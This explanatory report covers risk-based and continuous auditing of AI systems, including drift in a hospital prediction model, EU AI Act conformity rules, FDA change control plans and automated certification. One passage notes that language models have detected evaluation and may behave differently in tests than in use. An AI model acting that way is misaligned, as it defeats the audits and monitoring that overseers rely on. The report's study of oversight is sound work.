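# Risk-Based and Continuous Auditing of AI Systems

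## What risk-based auditing of an AI system means

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check, by someone other than the people who built it, of whether the system meets stated requirements. The practice comes from accounting, but unlike a company's accounts for last year, an AI system keeps changing after the audit. Its makers update it, the people and data around it change, and staff start to use it in settings where nobody tested it. An audit report from January may therefore no longer describe the system accurately in June.

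Auditors have two remedies, which they can combine. Risk-based auditing puts the most checking where a failure would do the most harm. In continuous auditing, software collects and evaluates the evidence automatically, at short intervals or after each change. Both leave open how often and how deeply to check a given system, and which signals show that it has drifted or departed from its intended behaviour. Another practical question is how continuous auditing differs from a conformity assessment, in which a maker shows that a product meets the requirements of a law or standard, usually once and before anyone buys or uses it.

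### A model that flags patients at risk

A hospital ward might use a model to compute the probability that a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, based on vital signs, recent laboratory results and medication orders. The ward team then reviews a list of patients whose probability is above a threshold. Software of this kind is common. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the maker's count, 731 US hospitals were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in August 2025. That model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

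Before anyone can judge the ward model, someone has to write a specification that states what the model should do and how much error the hospital will tolerate. It might require that the model's list include at least 60% of the patients who later go to intensive care, that at least one in five listed patients be a true case, and that the model perform about equally well for women and men. Any behaviour outside the specification is a deviation, whatever its cause. Without a specification, a hospital can still notice that its model's scores have changed, but it has no agreed way to decide whether the change matters.

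Validation means testing the model against the specification on cases whose correct answers, called labels, are known. Here the label is whether the patient went to intensive care. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, distinguishes three usual forms: internal validation on cases held back from the original data, temporal validation on a later period in the same hospital, and external validation elsewhere. The builders can do all of this themselves, and repeating it after release is called continuous validation.

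Monitoring is repeated measurement of the system in use, usually by the organisation that builds or runs it. Practitioners have trouble distinguishing it from auditing. At workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025, someone asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which lists six categories of monitoring from basic function to effects on society, treats the question as open. One workable distinction is who judges the system. The hospital's own data team monitors it by charting the number of flagged patients each week, while an independent person audits it by comparing that chart with the specification and giving a verdict that others can rely on. People disagree about how independent that person must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits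 of the companies with the most capable AI, does not accept a company's internal audit department as independent enough.

Most conformity assessments and many audits are point-in-time assessments, whose evidence describes the system during one limited period. This is not enough because systems change.

### How a system that passed can later deviate

Kopanitsa tracked a model much like the one on the ward across 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. Before release, it ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a patient who went to intensive care has a higher score than one who did not; random guessing gives 0.5.) After the first six months of use, the AUROC had fallen modestly to 0.78. The predicted probabilities became inaccurate sooner and by a larger margin. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are as spread out as real ones,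 fell from 1.01 to 0.71, which means high predictions had become too high and low ones too low. If the published slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%.

The model, its threshold and its intended use had not changed, but vital signs and laboratory results were missing more often at the moment of prediction, and calibration was worse when more of them were missing. The study covers four systems in one healthcare organisation and was not an experiment, so it cannot settle whether the missing data caused the decline. It does show that a model can leave its validated state without any change to its code.

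Changed inputs are one of several causes of deviation. These causes differ in whether the auditee (here the hospital) makes the change and whether it knows the change has happened.

| Cause | Example on the ward | Does the hospital cause it? | Does the hospital know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift: the inputs change | A new laboratory instrument gives higher readings than the old one | Sometimes | It knows about the instrument, seldom about the effect |
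| Concept drift: the relation between inputs and correct answers changes | With a better treatment, fewer patients with the same readings go on to intensive care | Sometimes | Only once outcomes come in |
| Model update | Version 2 replaces version 1 | Yes, unless the supplier does it | Yes, provided the supplier gives notice |
| Changed prompt or configuration | A manager raises the threshold to shorten the list | Yes | Yes |
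| New tools or permissions | The system may now order a blood test itself | Yes | Yes |
| New users or settings | The maternity ward starts to use the list | Usually | Often, though staff can start without telling anyone |
| Different behaviour in tests and in use | The test records were complete; live records have gaps | Not on purpose | Usually not |

COVID-19 produced a large case of data drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of the Epic model. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each health system, the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The study did not measure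 accuracy, and the alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The inputs had certainly drifted, but whether the model had deviated depends on the specification. A specification that capped the number of alerts would give a different answer from one that covered only accuracy.

Papers differ on how to separate data drift from concept drift. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* classifies updated treatment guidelines as concept drift, while *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* treats new guidelines as a cause of data drift. The distinction is still useful because an auditor can see data drift in the inputs on the day it happens but can't detect concept drift until labels arrive.

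A model can fail without any time passing if it moves to a place unlike the one that supplied its training data. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls this mismatch "setting drift". With the second Epic model, one of the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied needed an alert threshold of 14 on a scale of 100 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another needed 37, even though each had first tuned the model on its own patients. If the first had copied the second's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it intended, even if the model had passed every test elsewhere.

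The same study found that the second version of Epic's model, which replaced a regression formula with a large collection of decision trees, beat the first at all four sites. Despite this improvement, the update made every earlier audit out of date, because those audits had examined a different model. Systems that change after release through retraining, updates, new tools or learning in use are called adaptive systems, and their audits normally go out of date in this way.

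Configuration and permissions matter most for systems built on language models, whose behaviour depends on a prompt, the standing written instructions that accompany each request. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that writes a short reason next to each name on the list. Rewording the prompt can change those reasons overnight, even if the model stays the same. If the hospital then lets the system order tests, errors are no more likely than before but are more severe, because a mistake that a nurse would once have read and ignored now reaches the patient directly.

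Unlike the other causes, the gap between tests and use already exists on the day of the audit. It is often an accident of design. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, which Wong, Currey and colleagues list as one possible reason why it performed worse outside the company than inside. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects infection, so a score that rises afterwards looks good on old records but tells the doctor little. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in one outside validation the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Language models may also behave differently in tests than in use, because Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated.

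An auditor therefore needs more than one way to detect problems. A duty to report changes will reveal the updates, settings and permissions that the hospital controls, but not drift, which has to be measured, or a supplier's unannounced update to a model that the hospital rents online. Repeating the original test, however often, will not expose a system that behaves well only in that test.

### What an auditor varies with risk

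Nobody can check everything all the time, and risk is the usual basis for choosing. In its simplest form it is a product:

risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose a second model predicts which outpatients will miss their appointments. In a given year, the ward model has a 10% chance of a deviation that delays intensive care for 20 patients, and the appointments model has a 50% chance of one that wastes 200 slots. If a delayed transfer counts as 1,000 times worse than a wasted slot, the ward model's risk is 0.1 × 20 × 1,000 = 2,000 and the appointments model's is 0.5 × 200 × 1 = 100. The ward model is a fifth as likely to deviate but carries twenty times the risk. These numbers are invented, and the factor of 1,000, which makes the ward model's risk the larger one, is a moral judgement. Real risk scores also rest on such judgements, even when they are left unstated.

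An auditor can use this ranking to adjust four things. The first is which systems to audit. The ward model gets an audit every year, and the appointments model perhaps gets a questionnaire. The second is which of the ward model's requirements to test most closely. Missed patients come first, but false flags also matter because staff stop reading a list that is mostly wrong. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the second Epic model flagged did not have sepsis.

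Cadence, or how often a check recurs, is also adjustable. More frequent checks shorten the detection delay, the time between the start of a deviation and its discovery, but they don't prevent deviations from starting. If a deviation is equally likely to begin on any day and the check always finds it, the deviation lasts six months on average with a yearly check and about two weeks with a monthly one. *Frontier AI Auditing* bases cadence first on how fast the thing being examined changes, then on risk. It also adds reviews triggered by events such as a new release or a serious incident.

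The last decision is how deep the audit should go. An auditor can read the hospital's paperwork, rerun the validation on this month's patients, or go through logs and interview the staff who set the threshold. The assurance level is a grade for how much confidence the conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access, time and methods. A shallow audit of a dangerous system can be worse than no audit if readers think its assurance level is higher than it is.

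Risk-based auditing depends on turning risks into something measurable. In *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning*, Knoblauch and Großmann (2023) describe three steps, which are to identify a risk, write a requirement that reduces it, and find a measurement that shows whether the system meets the requirement. On the ward, the risk might be that the model overlooks very old patients. The requirement might then be a minimum catch rate for patients over 80, and the measurement a monthly count against the labels. The last step is the weak one, because Knoblauch and Großmann find that existing risk frameworks are ambiguous about how to measure what they require, so two competent auditors could measure different things for the same requirement.

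### From accounting to machine learning

Accountants faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when company records moved from paper into databases that changed all day. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 1989, reprinted 2018) proposed embedded audit modules, which are sections of code inside a company's own programs that record in real time whatever an auditor would want to see. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories built for the company's internal auditors. It drew figures from large paperless systems into a separate workstation.

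*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) uses telephone billing to show how continuous auditing works. The software took simple counts from daily reports, such as the number of bills due and the number held back by errors, and tested the relations among them. For instance, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, less those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the amount held over. A result outside its limits raised an alarm at one of four levels. The lowest indicated a minor fault in the auditing software, the third called in the auditor, and the highest warned top management. The software ran tests every day that auditors had run once a year, and people looked only at the exceptions.

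Continuous auditing spread more slowly than its inventors hoped. Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi (2018), who favour it, call its adoption "nominal to date" in *Continuous Auditing*. They note that it is now used mainly by internal audit departments, and concede that nobody had tested empirically whether it improves audits.

Continuous auditing reached AI through software engineering. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 developers were settling on DevOps, which combines writing and running software so that teams can release small changes often and test them automatically. MLOps later extended the practice to machine learning. Knoblauch and Großmann point out that each change goes unaudited until the next scheduled certification, and they propose a certificate that automated audits can issue or revoke. Minkkinen and colleagues instead took the concept directly from financial and IT auditing.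 Their 2022 paper, which *Auditing of AI* (2024) summarises, defines continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically checks an AI system against norms and standards. *AuditMAI* (2024), which also starts from financial auditing, found that clear standards, requirements and tools for such auditing did not yet exist.

Better tools will not remove one limit of the accounting model. The billing check relied on an equation that had to balance every day, but a ward model has no such equation. Its specification allows it to be wrong about some patients, so auditors can judge it only by its error rates. Calculating those requires labels, which take one to three days to arrive for the intensive-care model in Kopanitsa's study and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic system in the same organisation. Someone also has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm.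 Vasarhelyi thought that most organisations lacked the data and experience to set such limits even for telephone bills.

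## What conformity rules require before and after an AI system is released

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out which AI systems need an assessment, who carries it out and what happens when a system changes. Its current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke that includes the changes *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made in July 2026. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it sorts systems by what people use them for instead of calculating a risk for each one.

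The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications, marking exams and identifying people from biometric data. It can also be high-risk because it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check under the safety laws in Annex I. The ward model would probably count as a medical device, but the appointments model probably fits neither description.

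Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts its own name on it, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards is both the provider and the deployer.

### Assessment before release

A conformity assessment under the Act must show that a high-risk system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 43 sets out who carries out the assessment.

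For nearly all the uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone, through a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore complete its assessment without an outside audit.

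Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied official European standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the system's documentation. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can see the training and test data where relevant, but can access the trained model only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

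AI in products follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. A body that already assesses medical devices would normally assess the ward model. If a product law lets manufacturers rely on official standards instead of an outside assessor, they may still do so under Article 43, as long as the standards also cover all the AI requirements.

A notified body issues a certificate if it is satisfied that the system meets the requirements. Under Article 44, the certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, and the body can extend it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. Internal control produces no certificate that could expire, so the software for ranking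 applicants might need only one conformity assessment in its life.

Four or five years is a long time for a prediction model; the intensive-care model in Kopanitsa's study lost much of its calibration within six months. Annex VII, which governs the work of notified bodies, provides for periodic audits during that interval, and Article 43 as amended applies these to products as well. But Annex VII does not set how often the audits take place, and they are meant to confirm that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system. The notified body may retest the AI system during an audit but does not have to. An auditor could therefore find every procedure in order while the ward model is missing half its patients. Proposals for automated certification try to address this gap.

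### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change becomes the provider. A hospital that buys the ward model and rebuilds it to predict deaths instead of transfers would take over the supplier's legal duties, including the assessment.

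The definition clearly covers an unannounced new version that catches fewer patients. It fits drift poorly because it requires "a change to an AI system", and in drift the patients or their records change while the system stays the same. On a plain reading, the decline that Kopanitsa measured would not have triggered a new assessment, however large it became.

For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of those changes and of the system's performance, an account of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, and test reports on the planned changes. A statement that engineers will retrain the model when necessary is unlikely to be enough.

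It's unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it every quarter and it learns nothing in between. The answer may not matter much, because the definition of substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned.

Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. A provider with an Annex VII certificate must instead tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. The parts of Annex VII that Article 43 applies to products don't include this rule, so a medical device maker must look to device law for its duty to report changes.

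### Monitoring after release

Article 72 comes closest to requiring continuous checks. Its amended text, reproduced in *Post-market Monitoring by Providers*, a page of an online edition of the Act, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The duty covers drift, because the provider must evaluate whether the system still complies, whatever caused the change.

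Deployers such as the hospital supply much of the evidence. Under Article 26, they must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers people. A provider that has reason to believe its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

Article 72 does not specify what to measure, how often, or how large a decline should cause alarm. The 2024 version gave the European Commission the power to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendment removed that power so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must now publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a template that is voluntary according to the amendment's preamble. Until then, and perhaps afterwards, each provider decides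 what proportionate monitoring means.

### Which EU duties apply from which date

Sources differ on when these duties begin. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, lists post-market monitoring for AI in products as in force since 2 August 2026. But according to the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, obligations for high-risk systems will start in December 2027 and August 2028.

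According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, the amendment to the EU AI Act postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These sections contain the rule that makes a system high-risk, the requirements it must meet, and the main duties of providers and deployers. The conformity assessment procedure, in Section 5, and post-market monitoring, in Chapter IX, kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

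Digital Policy Alert is therefore right about the text of the law. But in practice, a provider can't evaluate compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, for a system that no applicable rule yet classifies as high-risk. The treatment of machinery supports this reading. The amendment moved machinery to separate rules, which must include the same monitoring duty by 2 August 2028, and the stated reason for that date is to align with the other high-risk rules.

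| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies; duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Conformity assessment procedure, certificates and post-market monitoring, with little practical effect yet |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification, requirements and main duties for Annex III uses |
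| 2 August 2028 | The same for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without any assessment under the AI Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. A supplier that launches a ward model in July 2028 could sell it for years on this basis, although device law would still apply. The supplier would also have a reason not to fix a model that drifts, because the redesign might make it subject to the full Act. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

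### The American plan for changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before sale, has developed the idea of planned change more fully. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. Congress wrote this mechanism into law for all medical devices. The current version of the FDA's recommendations for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Such guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

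A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each specific change the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, and the results the change must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

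In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the preceding version of the guidance, officials reduced the use of a plan to two questions, which are whether the description includes the modification and whether the manufacturer carried it out with the methods and performance specifications in the protocol. If both answers are yes, the manufacturer documents the change and goes ahead. If either is no, it has to apply the ordinary rules for modified devices, which will usually require a new submission because a plan should contain only changes that would otherwise need one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the August version also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

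Suppose a manufacturer sells the ward model with a plan to retrain it every three months on recent patients from the hospitals already using it, keeping the same inputs, type of model and purpose. The manufacturer will test each new version on the latest quarter's patients, whom it has kept out of the training data. It will release the version only if it meets the ward's specification: a catch rate of at least 60%, at least one true case in five listed patients, and catch rates for women and men within five percentage points of each other. The impact assessment lists better calibration as the benefit and an unusual quarter, such as one with an epidemic, as the main risk.

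| Retraining | In the description? | Protocol followed and targets met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring: catches 64%; 22% of listed patients are true cases; women and men differ by two points | Yes | Yes | Inside the plan |
| Summer: catches 57% | Yes | No, it misses a target | Outside |
| Autumn: catches 65%, but the team tested it on last year's patients | Yes | No, the team used the wrong test data | Outside |
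| Winter: catches 70% after the team added nurses' notes as an input | No | Not relevant | Outside |
| Later: the team adds children's records so that a paediatric ward can use the list | No | Not relevant | Outside |

The winter version is the most accurate, but it still falls outside the plan because nobody at the FDA has considered what might go wrong with nurses' notes. The summer case shows a limit of the plan, which applies only when the manufacturer changes the model. The manufacturer would normally keep the spring version in service, which needs no permission, even if that version now catches only 50% of the summer's patients. A plan can speed up a repair once someone has noticed the drift, but neither of the two questions comes up unless someone proposes a change.

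The European exemption for predetermined changes uses the same idea, that an assessor can approve a procedure for producing new versions instead of approving each version. The FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer may rely on it, but the EU's internal control procedure doesn't require any outsider to review the list of planned changes.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to organisations rather than individual AI systems. It contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certification is voluntary and follows the usual three-year cycle for management standards. An outside certification body carries out an initial two-stage audit, a surveillance audit at least once a year, and another audit of the whole management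 system before the certificate expires.

A surveillance audit covers less than the initial one. It typically includes complaints, internal audits, changes, and whether the organisation has corrected earlier faults. At the hospital, the auditor might ask for the last four quarterly reviews of the ward model and for proof that someone acted on them.

Yearly visits are a firmer commitment than the EU's unspecified "periodic audits", but an outsider learns little from them about any one model. A hospital with a badly calibrated model could keep its certificate if it had noticed the problem and opened a corrective action, while a hospital with an accurate model but no records could lose its certificate. The certificate is evidence that someone would probably notice a deviation, but the auditor may never test whether the model currently performs within its specification.

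### Reassessment of the most capable models

Assessments based on intended purpose work poorly for general-purpose AI models because customers use the same model in thousands of ways. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for these models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies that sign it can fulfil these duties.

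*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what the Code requires when a model changes. Measure 1.2 of its safety chapter calls for evaluations throughout the model's life when thresholds are passed for the computing power used to train it, the computing power it uses to produce answers, or its affordances, meaning what it can reach and do. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its report to the regulator when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model gains new tools. The company must reassess when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety.

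These triggers follow the causes of deviation more closely than a fixed schedule does. Giving a model the ability to run code on company servers can make an evaluation out of date immediately, and under the Code, new tools are a reason to reassess. But the company itself decides whether the change is material.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, combine scheduled reports and reviews with disclosures triggered by criteria that companies define. According to Kwon and Casper, large developers of frontier models must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Internal use means use by a company's own staff or systems, for example to write code or run experiments. Models used this way often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions customers get, and they may never have a release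 date to prompt an assessment. The developers must also review their published safety frameworks every year and state in them how they decide whether a modified model needs a new disclosure.

Researchers disagree about how much outsiders can learn from the quarterly reports. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either statute for checking whether a summary matches what happens inside the company. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data. Neither law defines "extensive" internal use, one of the events that should prompt a company to review its assessments. Ziosi and colleagues also write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. A quarterly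 summary is therefore regular monitoring that the company does itself and reports to the state. It becomes something like an audit only if an outsider can test it, which newer state laws on third-party audits and the White House Accord aim to make possible.

### When small changes add up

Kwon and Casper object that any rule with a threshold for important changes can fail to cover the combined effect of smaller ones. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February while connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. By March it may be a very different system, but the company has no duty to disclose the changes if it classified each one as immaterial.

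The ward model makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose the authorised version catches 66% of the patients who later go to intensive care, and a badly written plan allows any retraining that loses no more than two percentage points compared with the previous version. Five retrainings in a row each lose 1.5 points:

66 → 64.5 → 63 → 61.5 → 60 → 58.5

Every step passes, but the model has lost 7.5 points in total and no longer meets the hospital's requirement of 60%. If each test uses 1,000 different patients who went to intensive care, the standard error of the difference between two catch rates is about two points. A loss of 1.5 points can't then be distinguished from chance, so an honest team could approve a loss of that size five times.

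The best reply is that regulators can choose a better comparison. If the plan compared every new version with the authorised one, the second retraining would already fail, because it is three points down. The losses would also become easier to distinguish from chance as they accumulated, because a drop of 7.5 points is about three and a half times the standard error.

The FDA has built part of this reply into its rules. In the impact assessment, a manufacturer must consider the collective effect of all the planned changes, to show that the modified device will remain as safe and effective as the version without them. When another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare its device with the existing one as it was before any changes under that device's change plan, so that a series of small losses cannot lower the standard for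 the whole market.

EU law contains a similar answer in Article 72, which requires the provider to evaluate the present system against the Act's requirements, regardless of the size of the latest change. Once the total loss from the five retrainings puts the ward model in breach, the provider has to take corrective action, even if no single retraining was a substantial modification that called for a new assessment.

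This reply is convincing when the standard is a number that someone measures. It is weaker for the frontier models that worry Kwon and Casper, because a company's case for their safety is largely a written argument, with no catch rate to compare with January's. Some changes since the last full evaluation can still be added up. If each round of fine-tuning uses 1% of the original training compute, a rule that requires a new evaluation at 5% would apply after the fifth round. The effects of new tools are harder to add up. Permissions to read code, to edit it and to start training runs might each look minor, but a model with all three could alter its successors.

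When nobody can add up the changes to a system, the remaining safeguard is a fixed review date, which limits how long changes can accumulate before someone has to examine the whole system. That limit is three months for internal use under the two state laws, and up to four or five years for an EU certificate if the periodic audits do not include new tests. Kwon and Casper object that quarterly reports may be little more than "periodic snapshots of moving targets". The reports do catch accumulated change if the company repeats its full evaluation each quarter and compares the result with the original one. As Kwon and Casper describe them, the two laws require a summary of the company's risk assessments and leave the choice of comparison to the company.

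## How continuous certification works, and how it differs from a one-time assessment

Knoblauch and Großmann, of the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, designed an automated certificate that lapses as soon as a system stops meeting the certificate's requirements. Software collects evidence from the system, an auditor's program compares it with agreed limits, and a certification body issues or revokes the certificate.

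This method was called continuous audit-based certification in 2023. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published its successor in January 2026 as a technical specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). ETSI offers the method as a way to meet the intent of the EU's AI Act but acknowledges that the Act does not require it.

### Setting up the audit

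People do the set-up by hand, and the auditee does most of it. The auditee turns the system's risks into requirements and measurements, then sets bounds for each measured value and decides how often to check it. For the ward model, the hospital might check every day that no more than 10% of laboratory results are missing, and every month, once the labels are available, that the model still catches at least 60% of the patients who go to intensive care.

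The auditee also has to connect these measurements to the logs, datasets, configuration files and stored model versions produced by training and running its system. Some of these files already contain the number the auditor wants, and a short program can extract it. Other measurements require a test, such as how well a model handles faulty inputs. Logs don't record this, so software has to give the model faulty inputs and record the results.

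An auditor then verifies the scope and the measuring code. Knoblauch and Großmann rely on experts to match requirements to measurements, with the auditee's experts selecting the measurements and the auditor's experts verifying them. This step involves most of the human judgement in the method. Once the auditor is satisfied, the auditee submits the scope to the certification body and the automatic phase begins.

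### From evidence to a certificate

The automatic phase repeats after each new version of the model and at the agreed intervals. In Knoblauch and Großmann's example, a company requires at least 95% of its customer records to be complete and correctly formatted, a measure called syntactic accuracy. When the company's software loads the customer table, it logs a warning for each record with missing information, and those records count as incorrect.

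Suppose the company checks this every day. On Monday night it imports 2,000 records from a firm it has just bought, and 900 of them have no postcode. These counts are invented:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the table | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| Records with a warning | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Correct records | 38,400 | 39,500 |
| Syntactic accuracy | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Result against the 95% bound | Pass | Fail |

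Each day the company sends the auditor the number of correct records, the total and the raw logs with the warnings. The auditor's software calculates the share of correct records, compares it with the bound and writes a report with every measurement and an overall verdict. The certification body evaluates the report and updates a registry that customers can consult. On Tuesday the certification body revokes the certificate. The company can get it back by completing 400 of the faulty records, which brings the share to exactly 95%.

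Writing about an earlier cloud-certification project, Fanta (2021) asked in *Automated cybersecurity monitoring* whether a company should lose its certificate over one bad day, and who decides which failures are serious. Later answers differ. In an invented example from ETSI, the inputs to a sales-forecasting model drift past their limit for three days in a row. The model becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and its maker has eight days to retrain it. *EMERALD* (2025), a paper from a European project on cloud certification, defines a process in which the outside assessment body hears only of major failures. One company could therefore lose its certificate within hours over the same 94% that another company's customers never notice.

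### Three parties, four layers and a seal

The method divides the work among three parties because people trust a company's own declaration less than an outsider's. The auditee defines the scope and builds the measurements. The auditor verifies them and evaluates the evidence. The certification body sets the rules and decides on the certificate.

The software has four layers that follow this division. The bottom layer is the auditee's own systems for training, releasing and running models, which produce the evidence. The next layer, the audit interface or audit API, specifies which values the auditee must send, and receives them along with raw data or other proof. In the third layer, the audit layer, the auditor's software compares the values with their bounds. The top layer, the certification layer, holds the registry, which also records how often each report is due so that missing reports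 are noticed.

The audit interface lets one auditor work with companies that use very different tools. The auditor's software receives a value called "correct records" each day and doesn't depend on which program counted them. But through the interface, the auditor sees only the values that someone specified in advance.

The measuring code runs on the auditee's computers, where the auditee could tamper with it. To prevent this, the auditor inspects the code and takes a fingerprint of it with a hash function, which turns a file into a short string that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one character. If the auditee edits the code to ignore missing postcodes, for example, the fingerprint no longer matches. The auditee can also pack the code into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and the auditor then seals the container. Each delivery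 of evidence carries the auditor's signature, which the interface checks before anyone evaluates the numbers.

The auditee can retrain its model as often as it likes without losing the certificate, as long as the measurements stay within their bounds. If the auditee changes the scope or the measuring code, the auditor has to verify and seal the setup again. ETSI also calls for a new approval after significant changes to the system or its data. Someone has to judge what counts as significant, but the regular measurements continue in the meantime.

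ETSI's version can also link the assessments of several suppliers. If a hospital rents a language model, the hospital's assessment can automatically check the current conformity status of the supplier's model. This helps only if the supplier also runs a continuous assessment and measures something relevant to how the hospital uses the model.

### What the trials have tested

The method comes from cloud security. The EU-SEC project tried it on two services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. One service combined open-source cloud storage with a plug-in that encrypted messages and documents on the user's side. Another partner from the banking industry supplied the second. A tool called Clouditor collected evidence from both through an audit interface and checked the rented Amazon infrastructure under the first. The certification body issued a certificate after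 a successful evaluation.

Accounts of the pilot differ in how much they claim. Knoblauch and Großmann conclude that it confirmed the method's technical applicability. Pannetrat's *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification* (2020), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that kept the registry, says that the pilot demonstrated feasibility for a major Spanish bank. The project's report to the EU, CORDIS's *The European Security Certification Framework*, claims that the pilot showed the framework "covers the requirements" of sectors such as banking. The first two claims have better support, because the pilot implemented only a subset of the bank's requirements and none of the three accounts mentions a real breach that the checks caught.

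Success in cloud security is also weak evidence that continuous certification will work for AI. Software can check immediately whether a storage disk is encrypted, but it takes days to learn whether the ward model missed a patient. An expert may have to judge whether a language model's explanation is misleading.

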